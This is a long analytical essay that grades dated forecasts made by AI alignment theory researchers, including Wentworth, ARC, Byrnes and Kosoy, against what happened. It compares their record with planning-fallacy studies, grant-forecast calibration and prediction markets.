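She attributes both examples to faults in the usual guarantee, not in the agent, so solving them means finding a better definition of learning well. Mathematicians could check a proof that an agent meets the new definition, but someone would still have to judge whether the definition was too weak to be useful, because a researcher could reach the milestone by unknowingly weakening it.

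A mathematical conjecture is close to a forecast, because a proof or a counterexample can settle it. Physicalist Superimitation relies on Kosoy's conjecture that two agents of a certain type will reach similar beliefs if they live in the same universe, start with similar assumptions and share most of their evidence. This matters because an AI that served its user's values could still do great harm if its beliefs about the world were very different from the user's.

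Ordinary agents can fail this test. If Alice is much more influential than Bob, she may think that someone would have more reason to simulate her than him, and so that she is more likely to be living in a simulation. In Kosoy's framework, Bob would reason that a good simulation of Alice has to include the people she observes closely, including him, so the two would roughly agree. Kosoy calls the conjecture informal, so nobody can prove or refute it until someone states it exactly. She also gave no date for an exact statement.

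In 2023 Kosoy was "fairly optimistic" that her agenda would lead to a solution but found it much harder to say whether the solution would arrive soon enough. She thought that progress had been pretty good for the hours spent and that no obstacle had cast doubt on the whole endeavour, but that most of the work remained to be done.

Her view of how much time was left helps explain why she continued when MIRI did not. In a December 2023 interview with Will Petillo, she said she personally thought "multiple decades" remained before AI would pose existential risks. MIRI had supported her work, but she said its own researchers had turned to policy because they thought too little time was left for the theory. She argued that even if policy delayed dangerous AI, people would need the theory to make use of the delay.

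The calculation used earlier for Wentworth's odds shows how this difference could have led Kosoy and MIRI's leaders to opposite decisions even if they agreed completely about the mathematics. Suppose the theory needs 20 more years and is certain to work after that. If "multiple decades" means a median wait of 25 years, the chance of finishing in time is 57%. With a median of 9 years, the result of MIRI's internal poll that autumn, it is 21%. The comparison is rough because MIRI's researchers were estimating the arrival of AGI, not of AI that poses existential risks.

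Around the end of 2024, Kosoy reviewed her own 2023 report and described two papers as upcoming. One was on infra-Bayesianism, the framework that MIRI had singled out in 2020, and the other was on a new form of online learning. They came out in April and June 2025, according to Kosoy's LessWrong profile. Both forecasts were correct, but they were much easier to make than forecasts of new results, because the papers were based on results that she or her collaborator Alex Appel already had.

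Kosoy's group probably made more important progress on a problem for which she had given no forecast. In the framework behind Physicalist Superimitation, an AI could not treat running a computation as bad. If its user objected to simulating a suffering mind, the AI would ignore the objection. In 2023 Kosoy mentioned several ways around this, none fully worked out. In her later review she called it "by far the biggest issue" with the framework and reported a proposed solution, and a post on a version without the restriction followed in April 2025. If she had given this a 30% chance by the end of 2025, her record would now include a success that outsiders could weigh. Researchers who publish no odds avoid visible misses, but they also lose credit for results like this one.

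Kosoy ended the 2023 report with "See you all in 2028" and a footnote that read "I hope...". Together with an earlier report in 2018, this suggests a full report every five years. She publishes shorter updates in between, but a researcher who compared plans with results only every five years would learn very slowly how good their forecasts are.

### Mentors, students and deadlines

In her 2023 report, Kosoy also planned to put considerable effort into recruiting researchers over the coming years, which she hoped would speed up progress by a significant factor. Soares had recently argued that adding people to an alignment programme doesn't help much. Kosoy disagreed about her own programme, because it had many separate problems that people could work on in parallel.

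This effort produced the most precise forecast in the table. In February 2025, Kosoy, in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, planned to send applicants a mathematics test in early April and close applications on 1 May. She expected to accept two to four people to work with her from about 31 May to 31 August, mostly online but with a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. She said she was still working out the funding. She later added a note to the announcement saying that the programme would not take place that year because she had no money for it.

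Before cancelling, she had commented that interest was modest so far and asked people who had decided not to apply for their reasons. Low interest may also have been a problem, but she gave only funding as the reason. She left the original dates in place, so readers can still compare the plan with the result. The cancellation is evidence about fundraising and has almost no bearing on whether her theory is right.

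A lack of money also blocked another attempt to expand. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated appeal on the funding site Manifund, Kosoy asked for about a year's costs for a third researcher to join her and Appel. The appeal raised nothing. Her group did have other funding, and had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, some of it from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). But around the end of 2024 she still considered the number of competent researchers the bottleneck, so the hoped-for growth had mostly not happened by then. The failed 2025 programme did not contribute to it either.

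Manifund's application form asks for the most likely causes of failure, which researchers who set their own targets can easily leave out. Kosoy answered that she might not find a suitable person, that the person might not be skilled enough, or that the chosen research direction might be largely unsuccessful. This told donors more than a list of goals would have, but she gave no odds. If a funder had also asked for a probability, they could have scored her answer later. She promised "new papers" in the group's main areas of research but didn't say how many, or what result after a year would show that a direction had failed.

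Fixed-term programmes run by other people let Kosoy work with students without raising all the money herself. MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, had already sent her several scholars. After her own programme fell through, she pointed applicants to another fellowship, PIBBSS, and offered mentorship there in early 2026. Judging by the similar projects she planned for 2025, a typical student would explain an existing idea from the agenda more rigorously in a forum post, perhaps with proofs of some basic results. A student can usually finish such a post in three months, and anyone can check whether it exists.

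Byrnes was free to stop writing about competing AGIs when he lost interest, and stopping may well have been the best use of his time. A student with a mentor and an end date would find it harder to drop a project, but the project is also far smaller than solving alignment for brain-like AGI. Time-limited programmes produce more checkable results partly because they set easier targets.

Such projects sometimes also produce work that nobody planned. Hanna Gabor, one of Kosoy's MATS scholars, wrote about an approach in which several agents settle on a joint outcome by a kind of haggling. The approach did not exist when Kosoy wrote her 2023 plan, but by the end of 2024 she considered it the most promising direction for the multi-agent part of her theory.

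## Were missed targets reported as failures, postponed or redefined?

Kosoy cancelled her 2025 mentorship programme in a note on the original announcement and left the old dates on the page. Most misses are harder to classify. The six classes below each have a test, so that two readers would usually sort a miss the same way:

- Stated: the researcher recalls the target and writes that they missed it or gave it up.
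- Postponed: the researcher keeps the target but gives it a later date, or no date.
- Replaced: the researcher drops the target and takes up a different one, which is a pivot.
- Loosened: the researcher continues the work and claims success for a result that would have failed the original wording.
- Outside cause: the researcher blames something that nobody on the project controlled.
- Silent: the date has passed, and the researcher's later accounts do not mention the forecast.

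Some misses belong in two classes, since a researcher can admit a miss and also set a new date.

| Miss | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth: algorithms by mid-2022 | Stated, postponed | "Basically didn't happen"; he planned new algorithms without a date |
| Wentworth: a paradigm for the field by about the end of 2026 | Stated, replaced | He gave up hope two years early and planned to do more of the work himself |
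| Wentworth: 40% that the field converges by the end of 2024 | Silent | No later edition grades it |
| Wentworth: an AI winter by about the end of 2025 (missed or void) | Silent | The 2025 edition does not mention it |
| MIRI: the 2017 research directions | Stated, replaced | "Largely failed"; MIRI later turned to policy |
| ARC: progress on checking explanations by mid-2023 (probable miss) | Silent, replaced | Later accounts do not grade the forecast; ARC now gives the alarm lower priority |
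| Byrnes: a journal paper by spring 2025 (probable miss) | Silent, replaced | He published a PDF of his blog series instead |
| Byrnes: writing on competing AGIs in 2025 | Stated, postponed | He apologised and stopped for the time being |
| Kosoy: a mentorship programme in summer 2025 | Stated, outside cause | She had no money for it |

The researchers acknowledged five of the nine misses and did not mention the other four. They generally reported misses on their main projects but not on side forecasts. One of those side forecasts was Wentworth's 40%, the only published numerical probability from any of these agendas whose deadline has passed. He may not consider it a miss, since he expected the convergence not to happen, but nobody can assess a forecaster's calibration without grading forecasts like this one.

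No missed target in the table was clearly loosened. This is only mildly reassuring, because a target loosened enough to seem met would not be listed as a miss. The easiest targets to loosen would be those too vague to score, such as Wentworth's "workable paradigm".

How a missed target is classified can also depend on how far back a reader looks. If the record starts with "The Plan", Wentworth seems to have missed one target, the algorithms, and candidly admitted it. But in *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of his agenda, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023) noted that in April, September and December 2021 he had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. So the algorithms were at least the third version of a hope he had already postponed twice.

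### How experts explain failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what experts say after they turn out to be wrong. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics.

In some of his exercises, Tetlock also asked the experts how likely an outcome would be if their own theory was right, and how likely if a rival theory was right. These answers show how much the experts should change their minds once the outcome is known. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory, and an event happens that the expert had given a 20% chance if the theory was right and a 60% chance if the rival was. The odds on the theory should fall from 4:1 to 4:3, so the expert should now be about 57% sure of it.

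Tetlock went back to the experts once the outcomes were known. Those who had been right generally became more confident in their theories, as they should have. Those who had been wrong lowered their confidence far less than their own earlier answers required, and they tended to agree with defences such as these:

- The conditions for my forecast were not met.
- Something from outside, which no theory of politics could have foreseen, upset it.
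- It almost happened. (Some experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power argued that the 1991 coup had nearly succeeded.)
- I was right but early.
- Politics is too unpredictable for this forecast to count against me.
- I made the right mistake, because the opposite error would have been worse.
- I said it was likely, not certain, and unlikely things sometimes happen.

Any of these defences can be true. Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by about one percentage point, so an expert who had forecast the break-up of Canada could reasonably say that it almost happened. Tetlock's evidence of bias was that experts used the defences unevenly, seldom volunteering that they had almost been wrong when their forecasts were right.

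Several of the defences fit statements by alignment theorists. Wentworth could say that the condition for his AI winter was not met, because the new reasoning models were not overhyped. This would be fairly credible because it would commit him to his shorter timeline. Byrnes can always say that he is right but early about language models, since his forecast of a plateau has no date. The MIRI employee called a large research push the right bet, although it led to essentially nothing. That may also be correct, but outsiders would need to know the odds MIRI gave it beforehand to judge.

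There is also some evidence that Wentworth and Byrnes were not only looking for excuses. Wentworth judged his 2024 image editor more harshly than a similar result in 2022, and Byrnes admitted that many details of his main success were hazy.

Tetlock's questions would also have helped to interpret the failure of Wentworth's image editor. He and Lorell had not really expected their shortcuts to work. To use invented numbers, suppose the project had an 80% chance of failing if their theory was right and a 95% chance if it was wrong. Failure would then be only about 1.2 times as likely if the theory was wrong. A failed test can therefore barely count against a theory, without anyone making excuses for it, if the test was a poor one.

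### Does the changed programme predict anything new?

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, proposed a way to judge researchers who change their theory after a failure. *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970) describes a research programme as a "hard core" of assumptions that its members refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of assumptions that they may adjust when a prediction fails.

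Astronomy has a good and a bad example of such an adjustment. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune there. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so astronomers assumed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Lakatos calls a programme progressive if its changes lead to new predictions, at least some of which come true, and degenerating if its changes only explain away what has already gone wrong.

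In Wentworth's agenda, the hard core is the hypothesis that many different minds will use the same abstractions, and the protective belt is the mathematics that defines an abstraction. Jenner and colleagues write that he began with linear approximations, which did not work out, as he himself explained. He then tried defining abstractions as information that survives over long distances, and later as information that many parts of a system share. His work on natural latents came after their review.

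Each change added some new mathematics, and natural latents came with a guarantee about translating between two observers' concepts. But the agenda has produced few confirmed new predictions about trained networks, and none came from the image editor. By Lakatos's standard, it has been theoretically progressive but hardly progressive empirically.

ARC does somewhat better. Its matching sampling principle is a bold new claim about every type of network, and its algorithms have succeeded on random networks, though not yet on trained ones.

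Lakatos did not say how long a programme may go without a success before its members should abandon it. Paul Feyerabend objected that nobody could therefore use the test to decide what to do, since a degenerating programme might always recover later. Lakatos accepted that people may reasonably stay with such a programme, but insisted that they keep a public record of how it and its rivals are doing. A theorist would do this by listing the old forecasts beside the new ones.

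### The case for changing course

Dropping a bad idea early is usually good research. Suppose a group has six years and a supply of ideas, each with a 20% chance of working. A good idea takes three years to develop, but the group can tell after one year whether an idea is bad. If it spends three years on every idea, it can try two and has a 36% chance of success. If it drops bad ideas after a year, it can try up to four and still have time to finish the last one, which raises its chance to 59%. It will also probably abandon more projects, so anyone who judges groups by counting abandoned projects will underrate it.

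MIRI's leaders dropped their main research direction after about three years and said so. If they were right that it was progressing too slowly, continuing for another five years to avoid embarrassment would have been a waste.

*Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (Wentworth, 2022) compares a high-school student who wants to be a doctor with someone in 1940 who wants to build an amplifier out of solid materials instead of vacuum tubes. The student can follow a standard series of steps and try to make each one happen, but nobody in 1940 knew the steps for building the amplifier. The first concrete plans failed because of wrong assumptions that nobody had noticed.

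Wentworth thought the inventor should work on robust bottlenecks, meaning problems that many different plans would have to solve. For instance, the inventor could learn to build prototypes quickly, even from strange materials, and find ways to see the electric fields inside them. This work would probably have drawn attention to the silicon's purity, which turned out to be crucial even though no early plan mentioned it. The inventor would still write plans, but only as predictions of how things might go.

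He then applied this to his own work. After reading recent writing by Yudkowsky and Soares, he came to think that corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, was probably a better target than human values, and it replaced them as the goal of "The Plan". His research priorities barely changed, because he needed a theory of abstraction to describe either target.

This is a good argument for Wentworth's choice of research topic but a weaker defence of his record. If plans are predictions, somebody should grade them as such. He describes his main plan as the most likely route, which may mean only a 10% chance of success if there are enough alternatives. Its failure would then be unsurprising, but readers can know this only if he publishes the probability.

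The argument also makes it harder to say what would count against the agenda. If every plan fails, abstraction may still be the bottleneck, and the failures may even look like further evidence that it is. Here are three results that should lower confidence in it:

- Researchers on other agendas do not end up working on abstraction.
- Somebody reliably reads an AI's goals without having a theory of abstraction.
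- Capable systems that learn about the same world turn out to use very different concepts.

Wentworth proposed the first of these tests. He wrote that if a bottleneck is robust, more people should converge on it over time, and he cited Christiano and Garrabrant as early examples. The later evidence is mixed. The entry *Natural abstractions* on a website that reviews the field's agendas credits related work to several other theorists, including Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, who has his own theory of concepts. But it estimates that only one to ten full-time researchers work in the area. One of the three reviewers later had the impression that people discussed natural abstractions much less than in 2023. He suggested that this was because Wentworth was writing less about them and no longer mentored at MATS, and because people were more excited about newer topics. Such reasons also affect what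 researchers work on, so a lack of convergence is only weak evidence against the bottleneck.

Jenner and colleagues compared a theory of abstraction to measure theory, which defines probability rigorously but is not needed for a lot of useful work in probability. Alignment researchers might similarly make progress on goals and values before anyone has defined abstraction. The analogy made Jenner and colleagues cautious about the need for a theory, but they did not think it was close enough to refute Wentworth.

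They also found mixed evidence about shared concepts. Image-recognition networks often develop similar internal parts, but in one study they cited, networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations. In a separate debate on LessWrong, a critic asked what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis if existing systems with different abstractions did not. Wentworth could answer by naming in advance a set of networks and the concepts he expects them to share.

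*The Plan − 2025 Update* lists as an open question why engineers and scientists draw so many diagrams of boxes and lines. A reader raised a similar problem here, suggesting that people draw them because human minds can't track many interactions at once. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because it would need far too many arrows. If that is the whole explanation, the diagrams are better evidence of human limits than of abstractions that every mind would use.

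### What outside reviewers found

Jenner and colleagues split the agenda into nine claims, wrote formal proofs of two of its main theorems and checked their understanding with Wentworth. They concluded that he had made significant conceptual progress but that key pieces were missing. They were not convinced by his earlier statement that the core theory was "80% nailed down".

One of their objections was that the theory covered how much information two descriptions share, but not how easily anyone can translate between them. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original but is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. Two minds might likewise have the same information about trees in forms that neither could translate.

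Another criticism was that the definitions depended on the choice of variables. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, each one's position gives some information about the other's. But a physicist could describe the same pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles, and in the reviewers' example these two quantities share no information. An abstraction defined as shared information would therefore exist in one description but not the other. Wentworth replied that the universe has a preferred way to divide things up, because nearby things interact most directly. Jenner was not persuaded, since physicists often use midpoints even for large groups of particles.

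The reviewers also pointed out that the theorems applied only at infinite distances or in infinite systems. For example, a gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing next to it but not to someone in another galaxy, so it would not count as an abstraction in the infinite limit.

They found that Wentworth had overstated one of his results. He had called it "basically proven" that a small summary can hold all the information that matters far away, while noting that his proofs had not addressed the summary's size, which was the point of the claim. This comes closer to a loosened standard than anything in the table, although it concerned a milestone rather than a dated forecast. In his reply, he agreed that he had been overexcited and had made too strong a claim, and he conceded that finite systems had turned out to be harder than he expected.

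The reviewers reported two more problems that he had told them about privately. A proof he had mentioned in his 2022 update apparently did not work, and a proof sketch in one of his posts was incorrect. He was candid with the reviewers, but someone who read only his annual updates could have missed these corrections.

Wentworth defended his informal style by saying that it was a mistake to formalise an idea before finding the right form for it, and that academics put too much effort into making their work easy to defend. He also said that some of his reasons for optimism should not yet be clear to outsiders. He may be right, but this leaves outsiders with little basis for accepting his estimate of his progress.

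The later record supports the reviewers. Natural latents filled one of the gaps they had named, but at the end of 2025 Wentworth still listed the representation of information as an open problem and called natural latents arguably the first core piece of the theory. The core theory could hardly have been 80% complete before that piece existed. He seems to have adopted a stricter standard since giving that percentage, without correcting it.

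The same reviewer later stood by his criticisms but regretted not stating his overall disagreement more clearly. He and Wentworth had hardly seemed to disagree in the comments, but he still found Wentworth's writing about the agenda "wildly more optimistic" than his own view.

### Readers and defenders

Readers of the annual updates have made similar complaints. One commenter on the 2024 update quoted Wentworth's own warning that theory moving faster than practice can be a red flag, and argued that more theory would not be much progress toward results on real neural networks. Wentworth replied that he worried more that findings about today's networks would not apply to future ones.

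A reader commented on *The Plan − 2025 Update* that Wentworth did not seem to be making much progress "relative to your stated beliefs of how close you are". The reader compared him to the followers of Aristotle whom Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few examples to the most general laws, and thought he should first study particular words and concepts in detail. The reader also said they had not followed the research closely since summer 2024, so their view of the latest work deserves less weight than Jenner and colleagues' view of the earlier work.

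Another reader agreed and thought that perhaps 10,000 people in history had contributed at least as much to the understanding of concepts. This reader doubted that there could be a single formula for good concepts, any more than for a strong economy.

Both critics doubted Wentworth's estimate of how close he was, but they thought highly of his ability. The first ranked his alignment philosophy behind only that of Yudkowsky and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, and the second put him "very likely in the top 10" for his public understanding of alignment.

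Wentworth also has more straightforward defenders. In a different discussion, a reader who is usually critical of agent foundations wanted the work on natural abstractions funded, because separate AI models seem to develop similar representations. A sceptic replied that the experiment in question came with no description of its methods, and that similar representations would still be a long way from an AI whose goals people can rewrite. In *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, a public dialogue about a grant application, the person evaluating the application said he had generally liked a lot of Wentworth's past work.

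The annual surveys of the field are less useful for judging forecasts. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists agendas and their papers, and the website's entry on natural abstractions also describes how the work is supposed to help. Readers can use such lists to see whether an agenda is still producing anything, but the entry does not compare the results with what the researchers had predicted.

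### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people bet on an outcome, and the price works roughly as a probability. Several people have opened markets about these agendas on Manifold, a site that mainly uses play money:

| Question | Price | When |
|---|---|---|
| Will natural abstractions have achieved something important by 20 October 2026? | 27% | September 2024 |
| Will eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) still be a major problem on 20 October 2026? | 74% | December 2025 |
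| Will ARC's heuristic arguments substantially advance alignment before 2027? | 26% | September 2025 |

The user tailcalled, who opened the market on natural abstractions, promised to judge the agenda after four years. At the start, tailcalled thought the work had slowed down or got stuck. Unless the answer was obvious, tailcalled planned to consult respected researchers such as Wentworth or Byrnes, so Wentworth might help judge his own agenda.

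One trader asked what would happen if the work proved a dead end but led to something better. tailcalled answered that finding a good direction to pivot to would count as an important achievement, but that an unrelated pivot might not, and that they would probably ask the researcher whether the old work had inspired the new. None of the agendas published a rule like this in advance. The rule is sensible, but researchers who change direction can nearly always find some way in which the old work helped.

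*Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026* also allowed for a change of goal. The answer would be "no" if somebody found a practical solution or showed that the problem was easy or unnecessary to solve. It would also be "no" if researchers identified a much simpler part of the problem as what alignment really requires, and moved their efforts there. ARC's move to random networks would probably not qualify, because ARC has not shown that estimating their outputs is all that alignment needs.

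Jacob Pfau, a doctoral student who was building a test of how hard ELK is for language models, opened a prediction market on whether ELK research would produce an important result by October 2026. He wrote that beating current methods on a test he might produce himself would very likely not count, but that refining an existing proposal so that it demonstrably solved the problem very likely would.

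The prices are weak evidence. Only five people had traded in *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?*. tailcalled complained that adding play money to the natural abstractions market did not seem to motivate anyone, and considered pushing the price to an extreme to see whether anybody was paying attention. The traders were also partly forecasting the opinion of whoever would judge the question.

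A commenter on *Will the problem of heuristic arguments still be an open problem by 2026?* distinguished three possible results. If ARC had a method only for finite objects, such as circuits, the problem would still be open. If the method also covered statements about infinitely many cases but was too slow, ARC would have shown that a method exists, but not an efficient one. If the method was also efficient, the problem would be solved. Christiano's 2022 forecast of "significant progress" within six months would have been much easier to grade if he had said which of these results he expected.

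## Were these forecasts worse than those other people make about their own projects?

The theorists have missed most of their targets whose deadlines have passed, but most people who set their own deadlines miss them too. This tendency is called the planning fallacy, and it persists even in people who know that most similar projects ran late. We need to know how optimistic other people are about their own projects before we can call the theorists too optimistic.

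### Students and their theses

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports the best-known experiments on how well people predict when they will finish their own projects. In the first of its five studies, 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis estimated when they would submit it. Their best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5 days, and only 29.7% finished in the time they had predicted. Fewer than half finished by the date they gave for if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The 55.5-day average leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real delay was longer.

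Students who predicted later dates generally finished later (the correlation was 0.77), so a supervisor could have used the predictions to guess who would finish first, but not to guess when anyone would finish.

The second study covered ordinary tasks for the coming week, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. On average, the students were 74% sure they would finish their academic tasks by the time they predicted, but they finished only 37% of them by then. If every student had said 74%, their Brier score would have been about 0.37, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. The researchers told half of the students that they would check the predictions, but this made no difference.

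Of the students with an external deadline for their academic task, 81% met it, but only 39% finished by the time they had predicted. The thesis students had no such deadline and overran their predictions by weeks. Theorists usually have no external deadline either, and their agendas run for years instead of weeks, so a theorist who was only as late as the thesis students would be doing fairly well.

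In the third study, students thought aloud while making a prediction. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for finishing the work, 3% were about what might go wrong, and 1% were about past problems. When the students later explained why they had once been late, they gave causes that were more temporary and more specific to the task than those they gave for a friend's lateness. Wentworth explained the missing algorithms of 2022 by saying he had accepted too many invitations, which is also a temporary cause, although he called it his own mistake.

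Reminding people of their record was not enough to correct this optimism. In the fourth study, students predicted when they would finish a computer exercise. Some first recalled that they typically finished such work about a day before the deadline, but their predictions were still too optimistic. The bias disappeared only when students also had to describe how the new exercise could end up taking as long as their earlier ones. Of these students, 60% finished by the time they had predicted, compared with 29% of those who got no such instructions. But their predictions were still off by as many days, because about as many students were now too pessimistic as too optimistic.

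In the fifth study, other students predicted when people from the fourth would finish. Each observer saw one person's deadline and prediction, along with that person's plans, past record or both.

| Who predicted | Average prediction | Actual average | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The students doing the exercise | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 1.8 days |
| The observers | 8.5 days | 6.8 days | 2.7 days |

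The observers were too pessimistic, and no more accurate than the students doing the work. They relied more on the students' past records, but these students happened to finish earlier than their records suggested. So a critic who is more pessimistic than the researcher is not necessarily a better forecaster. This caution applies to Matolcsi's estimate of about 0% for ARC, although he had worked there and knew far more about the project than these observers knew about the exercise.

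Writing a term paper is different from developing a theory of agency. However, *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, cites studies that found it in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks, which makes it less likely that students are a special case.

### Grants and proofs

Professional forecasts about grants look much better. Staff at Open Philanthropy often attach probabilities to what a grant will achieve, for example a 70% chance that a charity will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reviewed 743 of these forecasts that staff had scored as true or false. Grouped into wider bands, his figures come out like this:

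| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 86 | 17% |
| Over 20%, up to 40% | 133 | 33% |
| Over 40%, up to 60% | 251 | 53% |
| Over 60%, up to 80% | 224 | 67% |
| Over 80% | 49 | 80% |

The staff's forecasts were well calibrated, except for those above 90%, of which only five out of eight came true. The overall Brier score was 0.217, only modestly better than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%, because the staff were not very good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Prieto notes that they made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes.

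It would be unfair to expect the same of Wentworth or Christiano. The grant staff were mostly forecasting other people's work, which makes them more like the observers in the fifth study. They also chose what to forecast, and many of their questions were about hiring or grant renewals, which are more routine than proving a new theorem.

The score may also overstate their accuracy. The person who made a forecast usually scored it too. Of the 1,345 forecasts ready for scoring, 602 had no true-or-false verdict. Most of the 602 were on hold until a decision about renewing the grant. Others were too vague to settle, took too much work to check, or depended on conditions that were never met.

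GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, did a similar exercise with 198 resolved forecasts out of the 660 it made between 2021 and 2023. It called its score "reasonable" but thought it still had a lot to learn about making forecasts useful.

Mathematics would be a closer comparison for agent foundations, but famous conjectures are a poor guide. The four-colour theorem took 124 years to prove and Fermat's last theorem more than 350. Conjectures that are proved within a month rarely become famous, so the famous ones greatly overstate the usual wait. Nor can we judge forecasting from the length of a wait unless somebody had predicted a date. The honours theses, though small, are probably better evidence of how well people predict the progress of their own research.

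### OpenAI's four-year deadline

One large AI company did set a date for solving alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Its goal was to solve the "core technical challenges" of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use many copies of it to work on aligning superintelligence. This was machine learning research, not agent foundations, but the goal was at least as ambitious.

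The announcement was more precise than most theoretical agendas. According to a footnote, solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan 2023), Leike put the deadline at mid-2027 and worked backwards from it. By mid-2025 the team wanted a good idea of which techniques could align the automated researcher, so that most of the remaining work was engineering, and by mid-2026 it wanted the automated researcher mostly finished, if AI models were capable enough by then. If the team missed its goal, Leike said, "we have to tell the public".

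But he chose four years because he wanted a goal that was ambitious, felt achievable and would still be useful if AI progressed very fast, not because he had estimated that the research would take that long. OpenAI said it was optimistic but "not guaranteed to succeed", and gave no probability. So the deadline was partly a forecast and partly a statement of when the world might need the answer.

OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, in May 2024, when both its leaders had resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never got close to the promised 20%, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more computing power. One source said nobody had told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the total every year, or very little until the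 fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

The four-year goal isn't due until mid-2027, and someone else could still reach it, but the team can't because OpenAI disbanded it before either of Leike's intermediate dates. The disbanding is evidence that the plan was too optimistic about the company, but it is almost no evidence about whether 25 people with the promised computers could have solved the problem in four years. Kosoy's cancelled mentorship programme failed in a similar way on a much smaller scale. Researchers tend to think about the research when they plan, but a plan can also fail because of a budget or a boardroom dispute.

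### Why AI 2027 got a numerical grade

AI Futures' scenario *AI 2027* (April 2025) describes, period by period, how AI might advance to superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the group's own assessment, concluded that progress on the measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

OpenAI's market value is a simple example of how such a grade works. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached that figure in about October. The rise took roughly six months instead of roughly two, so it happened at about a third of the predicted pace.

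The scenario's other predictions varied in accuracy. It predicted that a company like OpenAI would have revenue of $18 billion a year, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored only 74.5%.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives a number for the scenario's error because the scenario had predicted quantities that other people measure, with a starting value, a later value and a date. Such a prediction can be partly right, whereas Wentworth's thermometer for abstractions either works or doesn't, so progress on it can't be scored as a percentage. A reader on LessWrong made the same point about the scenario's claims on alignment, which could not be graded in the same way because they had no measurement behind them.

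Scoring the numerical predictions still required judgement. Seven of the 15 were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75% of the predicted pace and the median gives 84%, but the forecasters averaged by category, which gave a lower figure. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 104% of the pace in one version of their forecast and 66% of the pace in the version they originally graphed, which contained an error.

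They also marked themselves down on how much AI speeds up AI research, mostly because they now thought they had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025. One of them at AI Futures said this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh. Readers could judge that for themselves because the original figures had been published.

The 65% is for forecasts about an industry, not the forecasters' own research, so it isn't a suitable standard for Wentworth or ARC. But theorists could borrow the method. ARC, for example, could predict the number of parameters in the largest trained network it will be able to explain by the end of 2027. If it predicted 10,000 and managed 4,000, readers would learn much more than they would from "significant progress".

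### Counting the theorists' forecasts

Wentworth, ARC's researchers, Byrnes and Kosoy have made eleven dated forecasts that have either come due or been withdrawn. MIRI adds none, because it published no dates for its research. One of the eleven is Wentworth's 40% chance that the field would converge on decoding networks. It makes little sense to call that forecast met or missed, because he expected the convergence not to happen. The table grades the other ten three ways. The harsh grading counts every doubtful case as a miss, the generous grading counts them all as met, and the middle grading follows the most likely reading of each.

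| Forecast | Harsh | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: starts 2025 with the big picture | Met | Met | Met |
| ARC: three new results by about mid-2026 | Missed | Met | Met |
| Byrnes: a journal paper by spring 2025 | Missed | Missed | Met |
| ARC: progress on checking explanations by mid-2023 | Missed | Missed | Met |
| ARC: progress on defining explanations by mid-2023 | Missed | Left out | Met |
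| Wentworth: an AI winter by about the end of 2025 | Missed | Left out | Left out |
| Wentworth: a paradigm for the field by about the end of 2026 | Missed | Missed | Left out |
| Wentworth: algorithms by mid-2022 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Byrnes: writing on competing AGIs in 2025 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Kosoy: a mentorship programme in summer 2025 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| **Met** | **1 of 10** | **2 of 8** | **5 of 8** |

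The table excludes Kosoy's two "upcoming" papers because she gave no date for them, although both did appear. Undated forecasts can never count as misses, so including them would inflate the hit rate.

There is no good evidence here that the theorists forecast their own work better or worse than students do. Under the middle grading, the theorists met 25% of their targets, a little below the 29% to 44% that students met when nobody intervened. With only eight forecasts, that difference could easily be chance. If theorists had a 37% chance of meeting each target, the rate for students' academic tasks, they would meet two or fewer out of eight about 38% of the time. The harsh and generous gradings range from 10% to 63%, so the result depends more on how one grades a few vague cases than on the gap between theorists and students.

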